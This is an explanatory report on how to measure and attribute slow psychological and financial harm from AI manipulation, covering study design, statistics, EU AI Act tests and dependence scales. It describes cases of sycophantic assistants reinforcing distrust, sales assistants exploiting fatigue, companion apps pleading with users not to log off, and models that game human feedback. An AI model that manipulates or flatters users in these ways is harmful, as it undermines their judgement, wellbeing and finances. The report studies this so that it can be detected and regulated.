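# Cumulative harm from AI manipulation: how to measure and attribute slow psychological and financial damage

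## What cumulative harm is and why it is harder to prove than harm from a single event

Cumulative harm is damage from many exposures over time, each of which may be harmless alone. Smoking is a familiar example, since no doctor can trace a lung cancer to one cigarette. The idea now matters for artificial intelligence because many people use the same system every day for months. Chatbots, companion apps (chatbots built to act as a friend or partner), recommender systems (software that picks what a user sees next) and automated sales tools can repeatedly push a person's feelings, beliefs or spending in one direction, and some adjust each push based on how the person responded to the last one. The damage may be psychological, such as growing isolation or distress, or financial.

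Harm from a single answer is easy to picture. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathtub, the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the fumes put that person in hospital. An investigator can trace the injury to the answer without statistics by finding the message, checking its timestamp, asking the same model the same question and consulting a chemist about the answer.

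*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a different case, in which a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of what happened and contains nothing that a content filter would block. Across sessions, however, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance to them. If the user had stopped calling friends after some months, it would be hard to identify which reply did the damage. The paper offers the scenario as an illustration and states that it is not evidence that every system behaves this way.

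Financial losses can build up in a similar way. Suppose a shopping app's assistant has detected that a customer buys when tired, and sends them a friendly, well-chosen suggestion late on three evenings a week. Each suggestion leads to a £6 purchase. No single purchase is worth complaining about, but they add up to £936 over a year. The app's stated purpose is to help the customer find things. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by AI, distinguishes this kind of stated intent from a hidden one, such as selling more or keeping the user from leaving.

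### The basic terms

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or undermining their ability to weigh reasons. Persuasion by reasons leaves that ability intact, so the person can inspect the evidence and reject it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly the same distinction and separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It does "outcome harm" only if it changes a belief or an action and the change is bad for the person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead emphasizes influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. These definitions can disagree. For example, a customer who knows exactly what a shopping app is doing, but buys anyway out of exhaustion, fits the definition based on weighing reasons better than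 the one based on awareness.

Akbulut and colleagues also require that the influence be deliberate. The case of the distrustful user may not meet that requirement, because the assistant may have no aim beyond agreeing. This behavior is called sycophancy, which means that an AI system affirms what the user says or believes whether or not that is warranted. People will disagree about whether months of unwarranted agreement count as manipulation, but any damage would be the same, and equally hard to prove, either way.

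A behavioural distortion is a change in what a person does or decides that would not have happened without the manipulation. The customer might have spent £500 of the £936 anyway, elsewhere or at another time, so the full £936 does not measure the distortion. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person or group without the exposure, and nobody can observe it for a single person. Studies use other people for comparison instead, and most disputes about their results are about how closely those people match the ones who were exposed.

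Exposure is contact with the AI behaviour under study, and dose is the intensity, frequency and duration of that contact. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking AI, which shows simulated emotion, self-disclosure and personal interest to build a bond with the user. They set the intensity directly by adding an adjustable signal to the model's internal activity, which made it warmer or colder by known steps. They used "dose" only for that setting and "exposure" for repetition, comparing a single conversation with conversations every weekday for four weeks. Researchers can't set the intensity this way in everyday use. Duration and frequency also need to be recorded separately, because forty minutes on a Sunday and six minutes each day add up to about the same weekly time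 but may affect a person differently.

Confounding is a false or distorted link between exposure and harm, produced by something that influences both. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an earlier finding that may reflect confounding. People with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and companionship use was associated with lower well-being. Having few friends could separately lead to both the chatbot use and the lower well-being. In reverse causation, the supposed harm leads to the exposure, as when people turn to chatbots because they are already lonely.

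A randomised trial, which assigns people to versions of the system by chance, deals with both problems, but only for what it assigns. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. As Li and colleagues point out, the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so heavier use may have harmed people, people who were already doing worse may have used the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both.

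Relative risk is the risk of harm among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people. If 6 in 100 users develop a problem and 5 in 100 comparable non-users do, the relative risk is 1.2. This ratio can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways that affect their risk.

### Why slow harm leaves weak evidence

Claims of cumulative harm have already reached legislators and courts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions harms that accumulate over time, and lawsuits have followed the deaths of young chatbot users. Such claims are hard to assess because several problems weaken the evidence, each in a different way.

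The bathtub answer is itself evidence of the harm, but when someone's trust or confidence changes slowly, there may be no single message that shows it. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) sort emotional harms by how long they take, and argue that harm that depends on more than one exchange can occur without any single output being wrong. Reviewers who label replies one at a time can therefore approve every reply and miss the harm.

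*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence that reviewing chatbot replies in isolation can miss a pattern. In the study, one language model played users with vulnerabilities such as depression, psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored each reply. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. It was worst where ordinarily supportive behaviour, such as validation, fed the simulated user's vulnerability, and it was significantly lower with simulated users who had no vulnerability. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. The study does not show what happens over months of use or whether anyone is injured, because no conversation ran past ten turns and no real user took part. The simulated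 users were also instructed to provoke failures.

Harm that doesn't come from a single event also has no date that an investigator can use to separate before from after. Timing within the record matters too. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who shows signs of distress ten times in one conversation with a user who shows them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but ten mentions in an evening may be curiosity, while ten weekly mentions may point to a person at higher risk. The two would look alike in a log without timestamps.

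Even if the investigator settles on a starting date, the user may change jobs, lose a parent, move house or grow up over the following year, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals shift too. A simple before-and-after comparison counts the effects of all these changes, good or bad, as effects of the chatbot. The chatbot also changes. If newer models behave differently from older ones, as in the tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, a customer who uses one service for a year may be exposed to several different patterns of behavior under the same brand name.

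The drifting baseline is more troubling when the person's standard for judging harm also changes. Ifländer and colleagues argue that long emotional shaping can alter what people notice and care about, so that they no longer register what they have lost. If so, questionnaire scores from January and December are not on the same scale. The argument is philosophical and comes without data. It is also dangerous for investigators to rely on, because they could treat any denial of harm as a symptom of it. It is better used as a reason to look for measures that do not depend on the user's judgement, such as bank records or hours spent with other people.

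Harm can lead to chatbot use as well as follow from it, and the best observational evidence so far points in both directions. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* attributes the difference to social connection being a more stable trait that is harder to shift in either direction. That may be right, but whether use appears to precede harm still depends on the measure used. Folk and Dunn also urge caution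 because their analyses were exploratory.

Following people over time does not by itself show which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Heavier engagement at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being after adjusting for earlier well-being and current engagement. Lower well-being was associated with heavy engagement at the follow-up, and largely with spending less time with people in person. But all three were measured at the follow-up. Someone whose mood had sunk for unrelated reasons might see friends less and talk to the chatbot more, which would produce much the same figures. The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its sample, and the people it lost may have fared better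 or worse than those who stayed.

Some harm appears only past a threshold, or after a delay. The shopping app customer loses £78 a month, and a small amount of savings covers the loss with no visible effect until one month the rent payment fails, even though that month's purchases were no different from usual. For psychological harm, *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier work on "harm creep", in which harms emerge gradually as a relationship with a chatbot intensifies, and on tipping points in dependence across whole populations. In Folk and Dunn's data, emotional isolation rose four months after use did. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues ran for four weeks, so both would have missed an effect with that delay. A null result from a short trial is therefore weak evidence about the effects of long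 use.

Harm may not rise steadily with dose, but investigators often look for more harm at each higher dose and treat the absence of that pattern as evidence for the defence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models and was lower with more effusive ones. Comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have understated the effect of the moderate ones.

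People also react in opposite ways, so an average can hide a harmed minority. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes identical systems intensifying users' existing moods, with good, neutral or bad outcomes. Interviews can't establish how common each outcome is. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking AI had no detectable average effect on emotional health, yet 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That 23% includes people who talked to the colder versions, so it is not a count of people harmed. The warmer versions added roughly one such case for every 23 people, compared with the colder ones.

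The obvious remedy is to look at subgroups, but this can introduce confounding and false positives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on social health, but participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater impacts on their relationships. The trial randomly assigned the chatbot, but not the tendency to see it as humanlike, so the comparison between those participants and the rest may be confounded. Testing many subgroups also increases the risk of false positives. If a system has no effect and an analyst tests twenty independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is 64%. A subgroup that the investigators named before seeing the data therefore deserves far more trust than one they discovered afterwards.

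Other influences in a person's life make the chatbot's effect hard to isolate. A user who has become distrustful may be going through a divorce, sleeping badly, reading bitter posts on social media and asking the assistant about all of it. The chatbot log records only the conversations, but in such detail that it is easy to overestimate their effect. Influences can also depend on each other. Constant reassurance might not affect a person with close friends but might considerably affect someone who has just lost them. When influences interact like this, it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot or the divorce caused the harm.

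Finally, the company usually holds the records. Mitchell and colleagues observe that private corporations own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data on conversations with AI. Outsiders rely on chats that users volunteer, and volunteers may differ from other users. Even a user with a complete transcript may not see the profile the system has stored or the objective that steers its replies. Character.AI stores every exchange from conversations that run for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Hong reported on 30 November 2026, in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, that the bankrupt company was about to sell these chats, that 42 state attorneys general were trying to stop the sale, and that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.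 Records that could show whether a system harmed its users may therefore go to a buyer before any investigator has read them, and the transfer may itself cause harm.

### The trajectory-neglect argument

Li and colleagues think that difficulties like these have skewed the whole field of AI safety. They argue that a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic is easy to imagine, and a dangerous answer is easy to copy, reproduce and hand to a team to fix. Slow harm has no comparable moment, its causes are tangled, and measuring it means choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. An organisation that treats what it can easily count as a complete account of safety will therefore miss slow harm. Li and colleagues use the term trajectory neglect for this tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because assessments favour vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and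 identifiable incidents.

The main practical implication of the thesis is that a developer who samples a system's outputs and finds none unacceptable cannot conclude from this that the system is safe for sustained use. This holds even when the sample contains long conversations, if the assessors label only the final answer.

Li and colleagues also give reasons why conversation might be riskier than a social media feed. A chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection, while a feed mainly chooses among existing posts. It can also infer fears and loyalties from what the user says. If memory is on, it can use those inferences in later sessions, and the same assistant may advise on work, love and shopping. They present this closer feedback between chatbot and user as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured whether it makes the effects larger.

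Li and colleagues also caution that repeated use is not in itself harmful. People learn through repetition, advice is supposed to change what people do, and studies of AI companions have found momentary relief from loneliness. An assessor must name an adverse outcome in advance and then show its connection with the AI, and a long chat history proves neither. Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should match the AI's role, so a persistent personal adviser needs far more of it than a tool for one isolated task. This is their answer to the objection that long studies are expensive and delay useful products.

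Li and colleagues' logical point seems irrefutable, but their claim about neglect has less support. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that most automated benchmarks score single replies, and Mitchell and colleagues say that work on alignment has concentrated on risks visible at one point in time. But Li and colleagues offer no count of papers, tests or budgets, and several research groups have now followed users for weeks or for a year. Long-term randomised evidence remains scarce.

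### A worked example: too small to detect, large enough to matter

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm across a society. A harm that is barely detectable in a trial can still affect thousands of people.

Imagine a questionnaire that measures distress, with scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation (SD) measures the curve's spread; about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. A trial compares two equal groups, or arms, one with the system under suspicion and one without. By common convention the planners accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (a two-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If the system shifts the average score by d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

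n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift of 0.2 SD, which researchers conventionally call small, this gives about 390 people per arm. For a shift of 0.05 SD it gives about 6,300. The shift is a quarter of the size and the trial must be sixteen times as large, because d enters as a square. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which enrolled 2,028 people, the 95% interval for the effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. A shift of the size in this example lies right at the edge of what that trial could exclude.

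Suppose that 5% of users already score above a clinical cut-off, the level at which a doctor would start to worry. On a normal curve, that cut-off is 1.645 SD above the average. If the whole curve moves up by 0.05 SD, the cut-off is 1.595 SD above the new average, and 5.54% of users score above it. That is about 5,400 more people in every million users. A shift of 0.2 SD would add about 24,000. A trial that counted people above the cut-off, instead of comparing average scores, would need about 27,000 people in each arm to detect the 0.05 SD shift.

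These figures assume that everyone's score shifts by the same amount, which is doubtful given the evidence that people react in opposite ways. If 5% of users, with the same initial spread of scores as everyone else, get worse by a full SD and the rest do not change, the average shift is still 0.05 SD, but the number of extra people over the cut-off roughly doubles, to about 10,500 per million. If 10% of users get worse by half an SD and another 10% improve by as much, the average does not change, but about 4,200 more people per million still end up over the cut-off, because more people start just below it than just above it. Real distress scores tend to cluster at the low end, so the exact numbers would depend on the questionnaire.

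In the simple case, where everyone moves by 0.05 SD, the relative risk of passing the cut-off is 5.54 divided by 5, or 1.11. Confounding can easily produce a figure of that size. If a third of users but only a fifth of non-users were lonely to begin with, and loneliness by itself doubled the risk of passing the cut-off, users would have a relative risk of 1.11 compared with non-users even if the chatbot had no effect.

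## Defining the harm, the comparison and the threshold

A relative risk of 1.11 is hard to interpret until the investigator has defined what counts as harm, how much of it counts, and who the comparison group is. These choices should be written down before anyone looks at the data, because each can change the result and some can reverse it.

Suppose a woman of 34 separates from her husband and downloads a companion app. In the first week she tells it she wants to get back to seeing people. The app is warm, and when she tries to log off it often replies that it will be lonely without her. Nine months later she uses it for two and a half hours a night, up from twenty minutes. She sleeps an hour less and spends three hours a week with friends and family, down from five. She says the app suits her better than her friends did.

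### Four separate findings

Records show what the system did, including how many pleas it made when she tried to log off and whether anyone designed them. Seeing how the interaction developed requires reading both sides in order. For example, the pleas may have become more frequent as she hesitated to leave, and she may have begun to apologise for going. Most of the evidence of how her sleep, social life and spending changed is outside the chat. Whether the change was bad for her is a value judgement that cannot be settled from the logs.

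Finding one of these doesn't establish the rest, though people often assume it does. She might have found the pleas irritating and logged off, or an entirely honest app might have been so pleasant that she still withdrew from her friends. Studies also tend to provide evidence for only some of these. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations are evidence only about the system and the course of the interaction. Folk and Dunn's survey measured change in real people but not what their chatbots said to them.

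An investigator has to prove less of this for process harm than for outcome harm. For process harm, the investigator only has to show that the pleas undermined her ability to weigh her reasons for leaving, whether or not she ended up worse off. The evidence is in the messages, the design documents and tests of the app. But manipulative pleas are hard to distinguish from ordinary warmth, since friends also say they will miss someone. For outcome harm, the investigator must also show that she changed, that she would not have changed in this way without the pleas, and that the change was bad for her. A system can manipulate often with little effect, which is why Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments measured frequency and effect separately.

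Lawmakers have differed on whether a ban should include a harm test. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". As quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban does not require significant harm, so it is close to a process test. The ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also has no harm test, according to the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires both a manipulative process and actual or likely harm.

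### The test in Article 5(1)(a)

That ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions that must all be met, and require a causal link between them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts that link as a fifth condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

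Someone must place the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This condition covers both the company that provides a system and an organisation that deploys it, and is rarely disputed.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission applies "purposefully" to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, even if no human intended this. For example, a system may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or to game the human feedback used to train it. A technique that the user notices can still qualify if she cannot resist it. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the company has taken appropriate precautions. It is unclear whether the ban covers sycophancy. A model that flatters because human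 raters rewarded flattery resembles the Commission's example of gamed feedback, but its provider could call the flattery incidental.

The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. Intent is not required, and the effect need not have fully happened yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely. The Commission adds that the condition does not depend on when the harm will appear, and mentions addiction-like behaviour, which helps anyone investigating slow harm. The usual benchmark is the average individual in the targeted group, but regulators may look at specific individuals where a system tailors its influence to each person. This choice matters for the companion app because pleas that do not move the average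 user may sway someone who has just separated.

When harm is cumulative, it is also harder to identify which decision the technique distorted. The woman never decided to give up her friends, but one answer is that she decided each evening to stay a little longer. Consumer law, which the Commission recommends as a guide to "material distortion", supports this reading. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the new proposal makes explicit that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", consolidating an interpretation that had already emerged.

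The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user, another person or a group. The article does not mention accumulation. The phrase "harms that may be accumulated over time" comes from the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rule. On the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the phrase follows a sentence about exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A defendant could therefore argue that it applies only to Article 5(1)(b), the separate ban on exploiting those vulnerabilities. The Commission reads it more broadly, citing the recital when it lists cumulative effects among the criteria for significant harm under Article 5(1)(a).

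The causal link runs from the technique to the distorted behaviour and then to the harm. It has to be "plausible" or "reasonably likely", which is a lower standard than most scientists would set for a causal claim. To judge this, the Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. Harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor foresee does not count. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company does not know about. The woman's separation looks like such a factor, but if she told the app about it on the first evening, the company will find it harder to argue that it did not know.

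### Applying the criteria for significant harm

The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission offers five sets of considerations, borrowed by analogy from other EU law.

| Consideration | The companion app case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An hour's less sleep a night and two fewer hours a week with other people, but no diagnosis | How large an observable loss must be when there is no illness |
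| Context and cumulative effects | About 250 pleas, none of which matters much alone, during a separation | Whether an existing difficulty makes the harm graver or the app's share of it smaller |
| Scale and intensity | Two and a half hours a night; if 1% of 400,000 users show the same pattern, 4,000 people | How many people are enough, and how intense the effects must be |
| Vulnerability | A lonely adult who is not a child, elderly or disabled | How much weight loneliness has |
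| Duration and reversibility | Nine months so far, and nobody knows whether she would recover if she stopped | How many months count as long-lasting |

A regulator could reasonably decide this case either way. The duration and repetition support a finding of significant harm, but the lack of any illness weighs against it. Under the guidelines, loneliness is not a "specific socio-economic situation", so Article 5(1)(b) does not protect her on that basis, but exploiting her loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

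Under the guidelines, many small effects on one person can add up to significant harm, but apparently not small effects spread across many people, because the Commission says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A shift of 0.05 SD across a million users would not be enough by itself, even though it would push thousands of them over a clinical cut-off. An investigator would have to show serious harm to some of those people.

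The Commission's examples leave the threshold unclear. They illustrate the psychological harm the ban covers with a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover a companion system with human-like features that makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. An investigator usually starts without knowing which kind of app is under investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective, which seems fair.

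The European Commission had not published a revision of its guidelines on manipulation by early December 2026. It had published draft guidelines on the new bans on sexual images, with comments open until 8 January 2027, but these complement the 2025 text, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). In May 2026 the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that the existing bans already cover the worst addictive designs and may cover some companion apps, and marked both for monitoring. It set no figure for financial harm, and the Commission will watch how member states interpret "significant". The report also acknowledged a lack of practical experience with the bans, whose enforcement rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Fairness Act could matter more, because it would repeal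 the consumer directive that the guidelines use to interpret "material distortion" and re-enact its substance as a regulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Act.

So the investigator has to supply the numbers. In this case the threshold might be that the pleas cause the person to spend at least one hour less a week with other people for three months or more, together with measurable loss of sleep. Other figures would be defensible, but only if the investigator chooses them before seeing the results.

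### Compared with what?

Suppose the investigator can find groups of recently separated people who closely resemble the woman. The invented figures below show each group's average time with friends and family after nine months.

| Comparison | Hours a week | Apparent effect on the woman, at 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No companion app | 2.5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| The same app without the pleas | 4.5 | Loss of 1.5 |
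| Weekly visits from a trained volunteer | 6 | Loss of 3 |
| Her earlier self | 5 | Loss of 2 |

All four effects can be correct at once, because each uses a different comparison. Many people withdraw after a separation, and the app may have kept her a little more sociable than she would have been without it. The pleas still took up an hour and a half of her time each week. The company will prefer the comparison with no app, while a claimant will prefer the comparison with the volunteer.

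For a claim about manipulation, the best comparison is the same system without the technique. The Commission's guidelines are inconsistent on this. For manipulative techniques, they ask what people would have done without the techniques, but for deception, they ask what people would have done without the interaction with the AI system or without the deceptive content. The woman is worse off than she would have been with the same app without the pleas, but better off than she would have been with no app.

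An investigator building a neutral version of the chatbot needs to specify exactly what changes. Removing all warmth would test the effect of warmth as well as that of the pleas to stay online, and a curt chatbot could cause harms of its own. People will probably use the version without pleas less, and that difference is part of the effect because the pleas keep people online. Comparing only people with equal hours of use would therefore leave much of the harm out of the result.

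The comparison with no AI helps show whether the product as a whole leaves people better or worse off, but it requires a guess about what would fill the time, which might be friends, sleep or another app. A comparison with a human is useful to someone deciding what to fund or recommend, but a trained volunteer would set a very different standard from a salesperson on commission. Comparing an app with a human also does not excuse manipulation, because an app that manipulates no more than a pushy salesperson still manipulates. The user's earlier self is often the only comparison available for one person, but other things in that person's life may have changed in the meantime, so it should only support another comparison.

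### When the user approves of the change

The woman prefers the app to her friends, but it is not obvious on what grounds an investigator could call that harm. Education, love and therapy all change what people want, and people don't usually call a change harmful merely because the person would once have disapproved of it. Philosophers discuss a related problem, adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what their circumstances allow.

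One reply is to judge the result by what she wanted before the influence began. In the first week she wanted to see more people, and now she sees fewer. The app could hardly have shaped those earlier wishes, but this standard can also count a good change of mind as harm. For example, someone may start therapy to save a marriage and be right to leave it. Many investigations that start after the event also have no record of earlier wishes, although the first weeks of a chat log may contain them.

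Another reply is to ask whether she would endorse the change if she understood how it came about. This fits the European Commission's account of an informed decision, which includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. An investigator could show her the pleas, explain how they affected other users, and ask her again after two weeks away from the app. If she still prefers the change, that is substantial evidence against outcome harm. It is not conclusive, because she is judging after the app has changed her, and the investigator's explanation could sway her too.

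A third approach is to set aside the person's own opinion and look at her sleep, health, money and relationships. The Commission leans this way when it asks for "objective and observable effects". The objection is that someone has to decide which effects count as harm. Few people would dispute that lost sleep and unpaid rent do, but losing touch with old friends may not, because a person can reasonably prefer solitude.

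None of these standards is enough alone. A sensible rule is to call an outcome harmful when it conflicts with the woman's earlier wishes, it damages something nearly everyone values, and she does not clearly endorse it after learning how it happened. Her lost sleep might qualify. If she endorses her smaller social life after the two-week break, the investigator should report it as a disputed change. Her approval does not rule out process harm, since the pleas may have undermined her reasoning even if she is glad of the result, but the investigator has to prove that from the messages and tests.

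### Counting benefits

An investigator should name the possible benefits in advance, as with the harms, and measure both over the same period. Otherwise they might weigh one evening's relief from loneliness against nine months of lost sleep, or ignore the relief altogether. They should report benefits and harms separately before combining them, because combining them means deciding how much sleep an hour of comfort is worth.

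The Commission weighs benefits against harm for the same person. In its example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The discomfort of quitting is not significant harm, because it is temporary and unavoidable and the health gains outweigh it. This reasoning does not extend easily to the companion app. If the comfort comes from the conversation and the lost sleep comes from the pleas, a version without pleas would keep most of the comfort, so the comfort cannot justify the pleas. Nothing in the wording of Article 5(1)(a) allows gains for some users to cancel significant harm to others. An app that comforts nine people and seriously harms a tenth may still be worth having, but the investigator should report the tenth person's harm in full.

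## Measuring psychological change over time

After writing down what counts as harm, the investigator needs a separate measure for each part of that definition. The woman with the companion app lost sleep, saw less of her friends and may have come to depend on the app. All of that could happen while she scored in the healthy range on a depression questionnaire.

### Established scales and what they leave out

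Most studies of chatbots and mental health rely on short questionnaires that are older than the chatbots.

| Scale | Content | Meaning of the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA-8 | Eight statements about feeling isolated or left out | 1 to 4 per statement; higher is lonelier, with no agreed clinical cut-off | Whether the company a person feels comes from people or an app |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks | 0 to 27; 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression | Harm without symptoms, such as lost friendships |
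| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety in the past two weeks | 0 to 21; 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety | Calm that lasts only while the chatbot is available |
| WHO-5 | Five positive statements, such as feeling cheerful or rested, about the past two weeks | 0 to 100; higher is better, and 50 or less is a common prompt to check for depression | The reason for a low score |
| Lubben-6 | How many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in and could call on | 0 to 30; below 12 suggests isolation | Hours: seeing the same friends for three hours a week instead of five changes nothing |

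The cut-offs help doctors decide who needs a closer look, but they misclassify many people in a general population. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identifies 88% of people whom a trained interviewer would call depressed and wrongly flags 12% of the rest, according to figures in *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform*. If 10% of a chatbot's users are depressed, a survey of 1,000 users would flag 88 people correctly and 108 wrongly. The number of people flagged is therefore a poor estimate of harm, though a difference in that number between two comparable groups is still informative.

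UCLA-8 loneliness scores are harder to interpret for people who use companion apps, because one of the scale's statements is "I can find companionship when I want it". A user who thinks of the app as a companion may agree, and her score will improve even if she sees nobody. Whether that is a real benefit or a measurement error depends on how the investigator defined the harm, so it helps to ask separately about companionship from people and from AI.

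Researchers often shorten the scales to reduce the burden on participants. The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, usually because nobody would be available to respond to a worrying answer. In a study of companion apps, that question may matter most, and it is better to arrange for someone to respond than to drop it. Kirk and colleagues used 23 questions, combining a four-question version of the PHQ and GAD with the UCLA-8, WHO-5 and Lubben-6. The answers overlapped so much that the researchers reduced them to two scores, emotional health and social health. This reduces noise, but none of the questions is about how long a person sleeps, so an hour's lost sleep would have shown up only if it also changed how people felt.

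Similar scales can also produce different results, as two measures of loneliness did in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. The investigator should report the results from every scale used, not only the main measure named in advance.

### Scales for dependence on AI

Newer questionnaires ask directly about emotional dependence on AI or problematic use, usually meaning use that a person cannot control and that disrupts the rest of life. Vasiliu (2026) counts at least seven in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a longer one in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tests a Spanish version of another.

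| Scale | Questions | Who took part in the validation |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11, on preoccupation, loss of control and impairment | 1,040 Taiwanese adults; 391 adults for the Turkish version |
| Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale | 5, on psychological reliance | 528 university students |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20, on loss of control, withdrawal, mood and negative effects | Chinese college students |
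| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8, on excessive trust, compulsive use and difficulty coping without AI | University students, for the Spanish version |

For these questionnaires, validation mostly means that the answers group together as the designers expected, are consistent, and correlate with related questionnaires, not that a given score predicts lost sleep or a broken friendship. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, so an investigator can use it to compare groups but not to diagnose anyone with AI dependence. The scoring also needs checking, since Vasiliu gives the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale four answer options per question but a maximum total of 55, which would require five.

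A deeper problem is that survey questions sometimes don't match the concept researchers say they are measuring. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies, most of them one-off surveys and 20 of them on students, and found this mismatch in several. One scale mixed items about difficulty stopping with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". Many scales also took their criteria from gambling, gaming or social media. Vasiliu warns that this can become circular, because a questionnaire modelled on addiction will tend to produce results that look like addiction.

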